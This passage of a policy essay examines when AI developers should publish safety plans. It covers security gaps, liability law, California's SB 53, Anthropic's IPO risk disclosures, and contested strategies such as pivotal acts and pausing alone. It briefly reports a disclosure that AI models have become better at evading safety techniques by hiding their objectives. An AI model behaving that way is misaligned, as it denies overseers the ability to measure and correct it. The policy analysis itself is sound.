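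If a foreign intelligence service already has the plan, secrecy only keeps it from everyone else, including legislators who could ask why a protection is two years late and outside researchers who could point out that it won't work. The company may not know that the foreign service has the plan. Many of the national security experts RAND spoke to said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public.

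This is a strong objection to secrecy, but it mainly applies to the most capable states. Criminal groups and less capable states are more likely to be in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone. They might be able to use a description of a security gap but have no spy who could get it. Publication would then help them, even if the leading intelligence services already knew about the gap. A company therefore has a weaker case for secrecy when it cites the most capable states, because secrecy is least likely to stop them.

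### Three questions for each passage

A developer can avoid treating its whole plan as dangerous by asking, for each passage, who could use it, what they could use it for, and whether they would learn it anyway.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which research companies should publish, but their analysis helps answer the first and last questions. A thief, like a competitor, can't do much with a training method without the chips and engineers to apply it, but could sell it to someone who has them. How long the method stays valuable depends on when others discover it independently, which could take weeks or years.

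The table applies the questions to five kinds of passage. The answers are rough and would change with the details.

| Passage | Who could use it, and for what | Would they learn it anyway? | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can halt a release, and on what evidence | Few attackers, for little | Perhaps | Publish |
| Security level reached, and the date for the next | Thieves, to choose a target | Leading states probably would | Publish |
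| A specific gap in security | Criminals and less capable states, to steal weights | Often not | Withhold until the developer fixes it |
| Detailed test questions about biological weapons | People trying to build one | In part, with effort | Publish the result and the general method |
| Conditions for stopping | Rival states, to time their own work | Not reliably | Publish if the promise depends on what rivals do |

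The hardest part of a plan to decide whether to publish is the set of conditions under which the company would stop development. A rival state could use these conditions and might not learn them otherwise, but the public needs them to tell whether the company has kept its word. If a company promises to stop regardless of what its rivals do, publishing that promise could help a rival that is close behind. But withholding it would make it nearly useless as a public commitment, so there is still a good case for publishing it.

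Companies also have a reason to answer the questions in their own favor, because they can imagine a hostile reader for almost any embarrassing passage. A company can check by asking what the passage would newly enable that reader to do. If it can't name anything harmful, even in confidence to someone it trusts, it shouldn't cite security as a reason for withholding the passage, though it may have legal or commercial reasons.

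## How a published risk assessment can be used in court

Even if a passage would not help an attacker, a company's lawyers may object to publishing it because it could be used against the company in court. Suppose a company estimates that its next model has a 2% chance of helping someone cause a serious accident, and releases the model anyway. If the accident happens, the victims' lawyers can show the estimate to a jury. They could argue that the company should have prevented the harm, or that it deserves extra punishment because it knew about the risk. Customers and investors might also have claims if the company had told them the model was safe.

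The danger is greatest in the United States, where many of the leading developers are based, juries decide many of these cases, and plaintiffs can demand a company's internal documents.

### Negligence and product liability

To win a negligence case, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant had a duty to take reasonable care, didn't do so, and caused the plaintiff a loss as a result. Nobody has to guard against a danger they couldn't have foreseen, so a written risk estimate is valuable evidence that the company foresaw the danger.

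The estimate can also help to show that the company was careless. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a defendant is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it could expect to prevent:

B < P × L

The Hand formula for negligence compares the cost of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Suppose a developer's risk report gives a 2% chance of an accident costing $500 million, and its safety plan shows that the developer postponed a $4 million safeguard that would have prevented the accident. The expected harm is 0.02 × $500 million = $10 million, which is more than the safeguard's cost, so under the formula the developer should have paid for it. Without those documents, the plaintiff would need experts to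 estimate the numbers, and the developer could hire its own experts to dispute them.

A manufacturer can also be liable for selling a defective product. In many states, a plaintiff who challenges a product's design has to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A safety plan that lists safeguards the company hasn't installed yet may give the plaintiff that alternative. A product can also be defective if it lacks an adequate warning.

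Courts are still deciding whether a chatbot counts as a product. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character.AI to go ahead. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether the chatbot's design was defective.

*Raine v. OpenAI* shows how plaintiffs can use a developer's safety documents. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in California in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had discussed his plans with ChatGPT. In October they amended their complaint to compare successive versions of OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The 2022 rules required the model to refuse to discuss self-harm, while the May 2024 rules barred it from ending such a conversation. The Raines argued that OpenAI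 had deliberately weakened its protections. If OpenAI had kept its rules private, they would have had trouble making that comparison before obtaining the company's files.

OpenAI might reply that a refusal can leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to, which is a reasonable argument for the later rule. In its November 2025 answer to the suit, the company denied causing Adam's death. It said that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more suits followed in California that month, four of them over suicides. None of these cases had reached a verdict by early 2026, so nobody knows yet how much weight a jury would give to the published rules.

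### Punitive damages

Courts can award punitive damages to punish a defendant, in addition to the ordinary damages that compensate the victim. In California, a plaintiff can get punitive damages by proving "malice", which includes despicable conduct with a "willful and conscious disregard" for other people's safety. This requires clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than for ordinary damages. The plaintiff must also show that someone senior at the company took part in the conduct or approved it. A safety plan signed by the chief executive could help prove both malice and senior involvement.

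The classic case is *Grimshaw v. Ford*. In 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The driver died, and 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw suffered severe burns. The jury learned that Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable and that fixes would have cost a few dollars per car. It awarded $125 million in punitive damages. The judge cut this to $3.5 million, and an appeal court upheld the reduced award in 1981.

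In the document people usually remember from the Ford Pinto case, Ford staff compared the cost of a design change with the value of the lives it would save. The change would have cost $11 for each of 12.5 million vehicles, or about $137 million. The benefits came to $49.5 million, with each of 180 lives valued at $200,000. As the law professor Gary Schwartz explained in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), Ford had prepared the document for the federal safety regulator, using the regulator's own $200,000 figure, and it concerned fires after rollovers in all American cars and light trucks. Critics cited it as proof that Ford had chosen to let Pinto owners burn, but the judge kept it out of the *Grimshaw* trial.

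An AI developer might reasonably fear the same treatment. Anthropic's risk reports, for instance, have to weigh risks against benefits. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist Kip Viscusi tested how about 500 people eligible for jury service reacted to this sort of reasoning. They tended to punish a company more if it had weighed costs against lives before deciding not to fix a danger. Using a higher value for each life didn't protect the company, and could even lead to a larger award against it. The participants read short descriptions of invented cases and didn't deliberate at length like a real jury, but the result gives companies a reason not to do the calculation.

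Tobacco companies knew from their own research that smoking was dangerous and addictive, but spent decades telling the public that the evidence was uncertain. In 1999 an Oregon jury ordered Philip Morris to pay $79.5 million in punitive damages to the widow of a smoker, and the award survived ten years of appeals. Publishing its research would have removed much of the case for punishing the company, because a large part of its misconduct was deceiving the public.

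### Broken promises to customers

Under American consumer-protection law, a company acts deceptively if it makes a claim likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the national rule, and many states let customers sue under similar laws. A safety promise can be deceptive if the company never meant to keep it or continued to advertise it after it stopped honoring it.

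The FTC applied the rule to a security claim in 2020, when it accused Zoom of promising "end-to-end" encryption for video calls while holding keys that could unlock them. Zoom settled without paying a fine, but had to accept an order about its future conduct. Breaking such an order can be expensive. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating one about privacy.

An AI company could argue that hardly any customers read its safety plan, so a broken promise in it didn't affect what they bought. This defence is weaker for a company that uses its reputation for safety to win business. Anthropic, for example, tries to attract business customers by stressing how seriously it takes safety, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

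### Claims by investors

An investor who sues for fraud under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule, has to show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something important, and that the investor relied on the statement and lost money as a result. A stricter rule applies to the document a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) when it sells shares to the public. Investors can usually sue over an important error or omission in that filing without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone or that they relied on the document.

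A safety statement can lead to a securities case, as it did for the aircraft manufacturer Boeing. After a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in 2018, Boeing said the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". According to the SEC, an internal review had already found a safety problem in the plane's flight-control software. A second 737 MAX crashed in 2019. Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle the SEC's charges, without admitting or denying them.

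Boeing's problem was that its public statement differed from its internal review. An AI developer would have the same problem if it published an optimistic risk report while its staff wrote pessimistic memos. It could fix this by publishing the pessimistic assessment.

### Why vague promises are safer

Courts dismiss some boasts as "puffery", claims too general for a reasonable person to rely on or for anyone to prove false. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." on its own was puffery.

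Statements about good conduct can also be puffery. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), investors sued the insurer Cigna for praising its own integrity and describing its efforts to follow the rules shortly before a regulator found serious violations. The court dismissed the case because the statements were too generic for investors to rely on.

A specific safety promise is far more useful to the public than a vague one, but it's also far easier to sue over. If an AI developer writes "we won't train our next model until an outside team has spent 30 days trying to steal the current one and failed", anyone with access to the result can tell whether the company kept its promise. A careful lawyer would prefer "safety is central to everything we do", or would change "we won't" to "we aim not to". This may be one reason why the *AI Safety Index* found so few numerical thresholds in companies' frameworks,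 though uncertainty about the technology would produce the same vagueness.

A company can promise to run a test by a certain date and publish the result without promising that the model will pass.

### California's rule on false statements

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, which they can partly redact. The act also bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's most capable models or about how the developer manages that risk. Catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they are following their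 frameworks.

The ban doesn't apply to a statement that the developer both made in good faith and had reasonable grounds for in the circumstances. If the developer carefully estimates a risk at 1% and later evidence suggests 5%, it should be protected. It probably isn't protected if it sincerely believes the risk is zero because it never tested the model.

Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, and the maximum of $1 million per violation is tiny for a leading developer. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026), or about $1 million every 16 minutes. A finding that a company had lied about catastrophic risk would hurt it more by damaging its reputation, and private plaintiffs might use the same evidence in larger suits.

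A large developer that doesn't follow its own framework faces the same penalty, so every specific promise creates another way to break the law. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. More precise wording would have made the accusation easier to settle, possibly against OpenAI.

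### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published a preliminary prospectus, known as an S-1, for its first sale of shares to the public. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) quotes a warning from the prospectus that the company's public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". Anthropic has made many such statements. For example, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) notes that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

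The risk section takes up 93 of the filing's 335 pages. The rocket and AI company SpaceX needed only 38 pages for the risks in its own filing, as Boston 25 News reports. Anthropic was strikingly frank about the limits of its safety work:

- It tries to reduce catastrophic risks, but gives "no assurance that our efforts will be successful", as the Los Angeles Times quotes.
- It makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and can't guarantee that it will spot every capability it should restrict (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* summarises this passage).
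- Its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives. Nolan reports that the company's ability to measure whether they are aligned, meaning whether they pursue the goals it intended, "may decline as a result".
- It may discover some capabilities only after releasing a model, and then have to withdraw or retrain it. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes this alongside an admission that the effects of regular use on mental health "are not yet fully understood".

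According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, Anthropic also warned that customers might sue if AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, cause injuries, equipment damage or the release of hazardous substances. Customers might sue even if they had set up and supervised the agent themselves. Anthropic's terms of use are supposed to limit its liability, but it admitted that they might not be "enforceable or adequate" after a serious incident.

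CBS News quotes Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI accident. After an accident that large, victims who won in court might still collect little, because the company could run out of money.

The rules for selling shares give companies a legal reason to publish alarming statements about their own risks, reversing the usual incentive to avoid words that could be used against them in court. Investors can sue if a prospectus leaves out an important risk, but they have a weak case if it included the risk that hurt them. Risk sections often serve to prevent shareholder lawsuits, according to Observer's *Major Tech Companies Are Quietly Warning of A.I. Risks in SEC Filings* (2024). Meta, for example, told investors it couldn't guarantee that outsiders wouldn't misuse its AI.

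Courts have also made it risky to describe a problem as hypothetical after it has happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Google's parent company, which had warned about possible privacy failures without disclosing one it had already found. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the filing as saying that Anthropic's safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Anthropic may have chosen this wording because of that legal risk.

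A duty to warn investors pushes a company to disclose dangers, but mostly those to its business. Before the filing, the website The State of AI predicted that Anthropic would present catastrophic risk as a matter of regulation, reputation and liability. Chakravorti later complained that the filing covers harms "as they might become a cost to Anthropic" and doesn't count the harm to everyone else. Zvi thought that Anthropic had mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

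A prospectus also doesn't have to contain a safety plan, so Anthropic could tell investors that its safeguards are incomplete without explaining which ones it would build next or what would make it stop. A share sale can even make a company say less outside the prospectus. When the Los Angeles Times asked about the filing, Anthropic declined to comment, citing the rules that restrict what companies can say during the sale.

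### Whether keeping quiet helps

A risk assessment can be used in court even if the company never published it. During discovery, a stage of American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. General Motors never published a 1973 memo in which one of its engineers, Edward Ivey, calculated that deaths in fuel fires cost the company $2.40 per car. Lawyers for six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu used the memo in a 1999 trial in Los Angeles. The jury awarded the six $4.9 billion, which the judge later cut to about $1.2 billion.

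A company can ask its lawyers for confidential advice about a risk, and the other side in a lawsuit usually can't demand to see it. But the company can't hide the underlying facts by sending them to a lawyer, or treat a risk assessment as a legal secret when its engineers need it to do their work.

Publication still matters because plaintiffs may never reach discovery. American federal courts dismiss a case early if the complaint doesn't contain enough facts to make the claim plausible, and in federal securities cases discovery normally doesn't begin until the judge has ruled on that question. A published risk report gives plaintiffs those facts before discovery. People may also learn from it that they have a claim. Secrecy therefore helps the company mainly in cases that nobody brings or that end before the documents are disclosed.

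A company that stays silent can also be liable for failing to warn about a danger it should have known about, even if it didn't know. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a case brought by an asbestos insulation worker, a federal appeals court said that a manufacturer must have the knowledge of an expert in its field and must test its products. An AI developer couldn't escape such a claim just by never writing anything down. If it had published the danger, it could at least argue that it had warned its customers and taken reasonable care.

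### When writing nothing is cheapest

A developer might still save money by never assessing a risk in writing. In a hypothetical case, a serious accident would do $10 billion of harm, of which the victims could prove and collect $1 billion, and an angry jury would add $2 billion in punitive damages.

If the developer writes no risk assessment, the chance of an accident is 1%. Writing one helps the developer's engineers find problems and lowers the chance to 0.8%. Publishing it lets outsiders find more problems and lowers the chance to 0.7%.

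But the assessment also helps the victims in court. They would win 40% of the time if no assessment existed, 55% if they got a private one through discovery, and 60% if the company had published it. When they win, the chance of punitive damages is 10% with no assessment, 30% with a published one, and 40% with a private one, which makes it look as if the company hid what it knew. Publication also adds $3 million in expected claims from customers and investors about broken promises.

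For a private assessment, the developer's expected liability is

0.8% × 55% × ($1 billion + 40% × $2 billion) = $7.9 million.

The same method gives the other figures in the table, with the extra $3 million added for publishing.

| Choice | Chance of an accident | Developer's expected liability | Expected harm to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write and publish | 0.7% | $9.7 million | $70 million |
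| Write but keep private | 0.8% | $7.9 million | $80 million |
| Don't write | 1% | $4.8 million | $100 million |

Writing no assessment saves the developer about $3 million compared with a private one, but adds $20 million to the expected harm. It is the worst choice for safety because the engineers who could have fixed the problem haven't looked for it. A private assessment would be cheaper for the developer than none only if it cut the chance of an accident by more than half.

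Writing nothing becomes the most expensive option if courts penalize developers for not assessing risks. Suppose juries followed the reasoning in *Borel* and treated the failure to write an assessment as reckless, so that victims won 70% of the time and got punitive damages in 40% of those cases. The expected cost of writing nothing would then be 1% × 70% × $1.8 billion = $12.6 million.

Strict liability would also help, because a company would have to pay for the harm it causes however careful it was, and victims wouldn't need a document to prove that it was careless. The law professor Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes strict liability for some harms from advanced AI. Weil would also allow punitive damages without proof of malice, so written evidence of what a company knew would matter less there too.

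SB 53 requires large developers in California to write a framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Developers can still write less, for example by calling a risk "low" when a more careful analysis would have produced a number.

### Legal protection for candid assessments

Other industries have tried to solve this problem by limiting how people can use a candid report. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976, collects confidential reports of mistakes and near-accidents from pilots and other aviation staff. NASA removes the names before sharing the lessons. The FAA can't use a report to punish the person who filed it, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns about an unintentional violation in some other way, it will usually waive the penalty for someone who reported it within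 ten days. But the scheme doesn't stop an injured passenger from suing an airline.

Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can analyse its mistakes and send the analysis to a registered patient safety organisation, and patients who sue generally can't obtain it. They can still get their medical records and the other underlying facts. Courts have disagreed about where the protection ends. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court ruled that it didn't cover incident reports that state law required hospitals to keep. A similar law for AI might not protect the assessments that SB 53 requires unless it covered them explicitly.

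Some American companies have asked judges to protect candid internal reviews from disclosure even though no statute does. A federal court in Washington, D.C., accepted this "self-critical analysis" privilege in 1970 for the minutes of hospital staff meetings. Other courts have been sceptical. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), the federal appeals court for the western states refused to protect a shipping company's routine safety reviews from an injured sailor. The court said companies have good reasons to review safety anyway, including avoiding lawsuits. An AI developer based in California would be unwise to rely on the privilege.

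All these protections depend on confidentiality, so they make private assessments safer but don't encourage anyone to publish. The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of 1998 is a better model for publication. Companies were afraid to say whether their computers would keep working when the date changed to 2000, in case customers sued over a mistake. Congress generally stopped plaintiffs from using a company's readiness disclosure to prove that the statements in it were true. It also limited companies' liability for inaccurate statements they hadn't known were false. Customers could still use other evidence to sue over computer failures.

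Proposals for AI have tended to offer a bigger reward for publishing. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits over errors that occur when professionals such as doctors use their AI, if they publish certain documents about the model. Illinois's SB 3444, a 2026 bill that OpenAI supported and Anthropic opposed, would protect developers from liability for some very large harms if they had published safety reports and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Both bills would encourage publication, but by reducing what developers have to pay for some accidents, they would also weaken developers' incentive to prevent them.

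A narrower law, modelled on the 1998 act, could stop plaintiffs from using a published risk estimate as proof that the developer knew about the danger, while leaving the developer liable for the harm. Victims would lose some useful evidence. A developer might also try to protect damaging facts by putting them in its risk report, but Congress could prevent this by protecting only the analysis, as the hospital law does, so that test results and internal warnings remained available to victims. Congress should also not protect estimates that the developer knew were false.

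## Plans that are politically hard to state in public

A company might accept the legal risk of publishing its safety plan and still keep parts of it private because of how people would react. Suppose its executives believe the safest outcome is for their company to build superintelligence first and then stop anyone else from building it. If they published that, governments, competitors and many of the company's own staff would probably see it as a threat, even though it wouldn't teach a rival any engineering or help a thief steal anything.

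Several things that might belong in a safety plan are politically hard to state in public. A company might intend to use its lead to stop other developers, or want a lead so large that no country could resist it. It might want a government to take over AI projects or shut them down, which would alarm investors and foreign customers. Or it might be prepared to pause on its own, which investors would dislike and competitors would welcome. Anthropic's prospectus already lists political backlash among the risks to its business.

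The reaction to a plan also depends on who proposes it. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China publicly recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a partly redacted report on a national project of this kind, warned that existing supply chains could bring Chinese "trojan horses" into the project's data centers. If the head of an AI company had proposed the same programme as the commission, people would have wondered whether he wanted public money or wanted the government to shut down his competitors.

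### Using a lead to stop everyone else

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead, technological or otherwise, big enough to let its owner dominate the world. A company might want such a lead only to prevent a catastrophe. But a company that could stop every other AI project on Earth could also do many other things, and outsiders would have to trust it not to.

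In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case for using AI to stop other developers from building dangerous AI. He argued that a careful developer can't make the world safe just by building a safe AI, because a less careful one will build a dangerous AI soon afterwards. Someone therefore has to carry out a "pivotal act", a large task that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example was using AI to burn all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He thought no AI could be both weak enough to be harmless and strong enough to stop everyone else.

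Yudkowsky added that he didn't advocate burning GPUs. He said that all the pivotal acts he knew of were outside the Overton window, the range of proposals people can make without seeming extreme. So he chose an example that showed how much power was needed and that he could disown if anyone objected. Even in this unusually blunt essay, he didn't name the act he would choose.

The researcher Andrew Critch objected that intending a pivotal act does harm even if nobody carries it out (*"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, 2022). In a second essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he argued that other labs would fear that a company planning to burn everyone's GPUs might destroy the world by mistake, so they would rush to build powerful AI first and perhaps attempt a pivotal act of their own. The company would also have to hire people willing to violate other companies' property and other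 countries' borders, and its chief executive might then worry that one of them would turn an AI against the company.

Keeping the intention secret would only partly solve this. The company would still need those employees, and any of them could leave for a competitor and talk.

Critch preferred a "pivotal process", in which many states and companies each make part of the change. For example, they could make the internet much more secure and install devices around the world that disable any equipment running a rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded less scary only because it was vague. He asked who would control the devices and what would happen to countries that refused to have their computers monitored.

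The demand for detail was fair, but it doesn't address the point about rivals. Countries that take part in a process can object to its terms and check what the others are doing, so they have less reason to race. Critch didn't claim that they would reach an agreement.

### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

Private discussions about who should control a future AGI sometimes become public. In May 2015, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). That December, they and others announced OpenAI as a non-profit that would work for everyone's benefit.

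A few weeks later Ilya Sutskever, another founder, wrote to Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He thought sharing everything was right in the short term because it helped recruitment. Musk agreed.

By 2017 the founders had decided they needed billions of dollars and were negotiating over a for-profit company. On 20 September Sutskever and Greg Brockman warned Musk that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. They reminded him that OpenAI was supposed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", which Musk feared Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create (*OpenAI Email Archives*). In the same email they asked Altman whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals (Transformer, *New OpenAI emails reveal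 a long history of mistrust*).

The emails came out in 2024, after Musk sued OpenAI. Some appeared in court filings, and OpenAI published others to show that Musk had wanted a for-profit company himself. The emails gave both sides evidence for their accusations. The public also learned that OpenAI's founders had promised AI for everyone's benefit while disagreeing in private about which of them might end up controlling it.

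The emails don't contain a plan for world domination, and the passage about dictatorship argues against one. But readers saw many of these sentences out of context. For example, Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016* attributes the words about Hassabis to Musk, although Brockman and Sutskever wrote them when describing Musk's fears.

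OpenAI announced in its 2018 charter that it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. If it had said so in 2015, it might have recruited fewer idealistic researchers, but critics couldn't have used Sutskever's email to argue that its openness had been a recruiting tactic.

### Strategies that people have published

Some people have published strategies for using or preventing a decisive lead, so it is possible to see what happens when they do.

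Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a politically sensitive plan in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under the plan, a coalition of democracies would try to get ahead in powerful AI, partly by denying its adversaries chips and the equipment to make them. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer to share the benefits with countries that supported it. Eventually its adversaries might find it better to join than to compete.

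Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute replied that nobody could win such a race, because nobody knew how to control the AI at the end of it. The American government was already restricting chip sales to China. *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, said that by April 2026 the government's strategy amounted to "maximum acceleration" and keeping chips from Beijing. It disputed the premise of the race, arguing that the American lead was only two to three months and that no single threshold in AI gives anyone a decisive advantage. If that's right, a company or coalition that plans to use its lead to make the world safe may never have a large enough lead to do so.

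Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that a state close to building superintelligence would frighten its rivals whether or not it controlled the AI, so the rivals might sabotage the project. They might first secretly disrupt its training runs and, if that failed, physically attack its data centers. The three called this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". They thought it could keep the peace if states made their threats clear, let each other see into their data centers, and built those centers far from cities.

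Critics, including RAND analysts, doubted that states would know when a rival had come too close or could reliably stop a project spread over many sites. A state that guessed wrong could start a war. Whether or not the threat would work, it has to be public to deter anyone.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published the most detailed of these strategies, Plan A, in *AI 2040* (2026). In its scenario, the US and China agree in 2029 not to race, and they delay superintelligence until 2040. They put nearly all AI chips in data centers that both countries can inspect, and each keeps the ability to destroy the other's computing power. They also make all AI research public. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group expects inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips. The group assumes that China secretly uses the rest to train a military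 AI, and calculates that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage this way.

Plan A would require large sacrifices from the companies and the country now in the lead. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, liked the idea of public research but noted that it would mean making companies give up "ludicrously valuable" intellectual property and the US give up much of its lead over China (Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*).

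The reactions came from several directions:

- Supporters of faster AI development dismissed the plan as the work of "doomers", according to Semafor's *View*. The Semafor columnist himself liked its economic optimism but compared it to a fairy tale in which world leaders set politics aside.
- In an online discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter wanted the opposite of public research. He feared that someone would discover a way to build superintelligence with few chips, and wanted to restrict what researchers could tell each other. One of the authors replied that this would probably make it harder for the public to assess the risks.
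- Axios' *First look* (2026) pointed to a gridlocked Congress, tensions with China and an administration that had only just come around to the idea of AI safety. Vice President JD Vance had read the group's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, but reading a scenario doesn't commit a government to anything.

Even *AI 2040* was written with an eye to what its readers would tolerate. According to Astral Codex Ten, its team moved a passage about how to auction galaxies out of the main text because they worried that it would put off policymakers in Washington. Scott Alexander, who writes that blog and contributed to the plan, said he had been warned not to use "UBI" (universal basic income) for its payments to citizens. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the team, admitted in the discussion of the plan that he had been "a bit reticent" about technology for making people more intelligent, because the subject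 provokes people and he didn't think it was important enough to justify that.

The discussion of galaxy auctions is still in a public supplement, where anyone interested can read it. A company could also move its most awkward passages to a public supplement, though a journalist would probably find them.

All three strategies give governments, rather than any private company, the power to stop others. That may be part of why they could be published. Plan A makes this power the most mutual, since China and the United States could inspect each other's data centers. A company would find it much harder to publish a plan in which it held that power alone.

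### When a company should pause alone

A company may not want to say publicly when it would pause, even though pausing doesn't threaten anyone. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its implied commitment to pause alone if necessary. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and led the work on Anthropic's new version, explained his own views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He wrote that a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, and that he had "a private document" about what those might be, which he might later turn into a public piece.

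His main reason for not committing to a pause was that he couldn't specify the right circumstances for one with much confidence. They depend on the politics at the time, what evidence of danger a company has, and whom that evidence would convince. A company that wrote down the wrong conditions might have to stop when stopping would do harm.

He also expected a long period in which a company could show neither that its models were safe nor that they were dangerous. Anthropic was already in that position on the risk from biological and chemical weapons. It introduced extra protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

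Karnofsky thought that a company that paused during that period would look "deluded and over-alarmist", and that its competitors would find it easier to raise money and hire people. He believed that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity, though he chose not to name them. The paused company might also lose influence over regulation, because a developer may be more persuasive when it asks everyone to slow down while it is ahead.

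A company that pauses gives up a lot of money, so people have some reason to believe it is worried. Karnofsky accepted that a pause could sometimes work as a credible signal, but he didn't expect it to in the politics of early 2026.

These are stronger arguments against a binding commitment than against publishing the document. The employee who wrote it could publish it and say that it committed nobody to anything. Some readers would treat it as a promise anyway, and competitors might use it to predict what Anthropic would do. But while it stays private, outsiders can't compare a later decision not to pause with criteria written before the money was at stake. The document contains one employee's views, so it doesn't show that Anthropic has a plan for pausing.

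### Whether to keep such a plan secret

A company may have reasons to keep a plan secret besides avoiding embarrassment. It may want to keep several options open while it learns more, and publishing one of them could make it harder to choose another. Publishing a plan to stop other labs could start the race that Critch feared, even if the company later dropped the plan. And if a company asks for government control of AI while the government is hostile to the company, officials may use the idea against it.

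But a secret plan can leak, and a leak usually does more damage than a statement would have done. The company loses the chance to explain itself, and people have reason to ask what else it is hiding. Suppose a leak would do three times as much damage as a statement. Secrecy is then cheaper for the company only if the chance of a leak is below one in three:

chance of a leak × 3 < 1.

The chance that a secret plan leaks depends on how many people have to know about it. One person who writes an essay about pausing AI development can probably keep it secret for years. A plan to stop every other lab would need engineers, lawyers and security staff, and their emails could come out in a lawsuit, as the OpenAI founders' emails did. But those emails stayed private for seven years or more, while OpenAI became one of the world's leading AI companies. A company that cares mostly about the next few years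 might decide that secrecy is worth the risk.

If a company plans to use superintelligence to stop other projects, the plan affects people in every country, and they can't object to it or vote for a government that would forbid it unless they know about it. Employees also need to know, because they might not want to help build an AI for that purpose. The plans that most need secrecy, such as one that works only if it surprises rivals, tend to be those that other people have the best reasons to contest.

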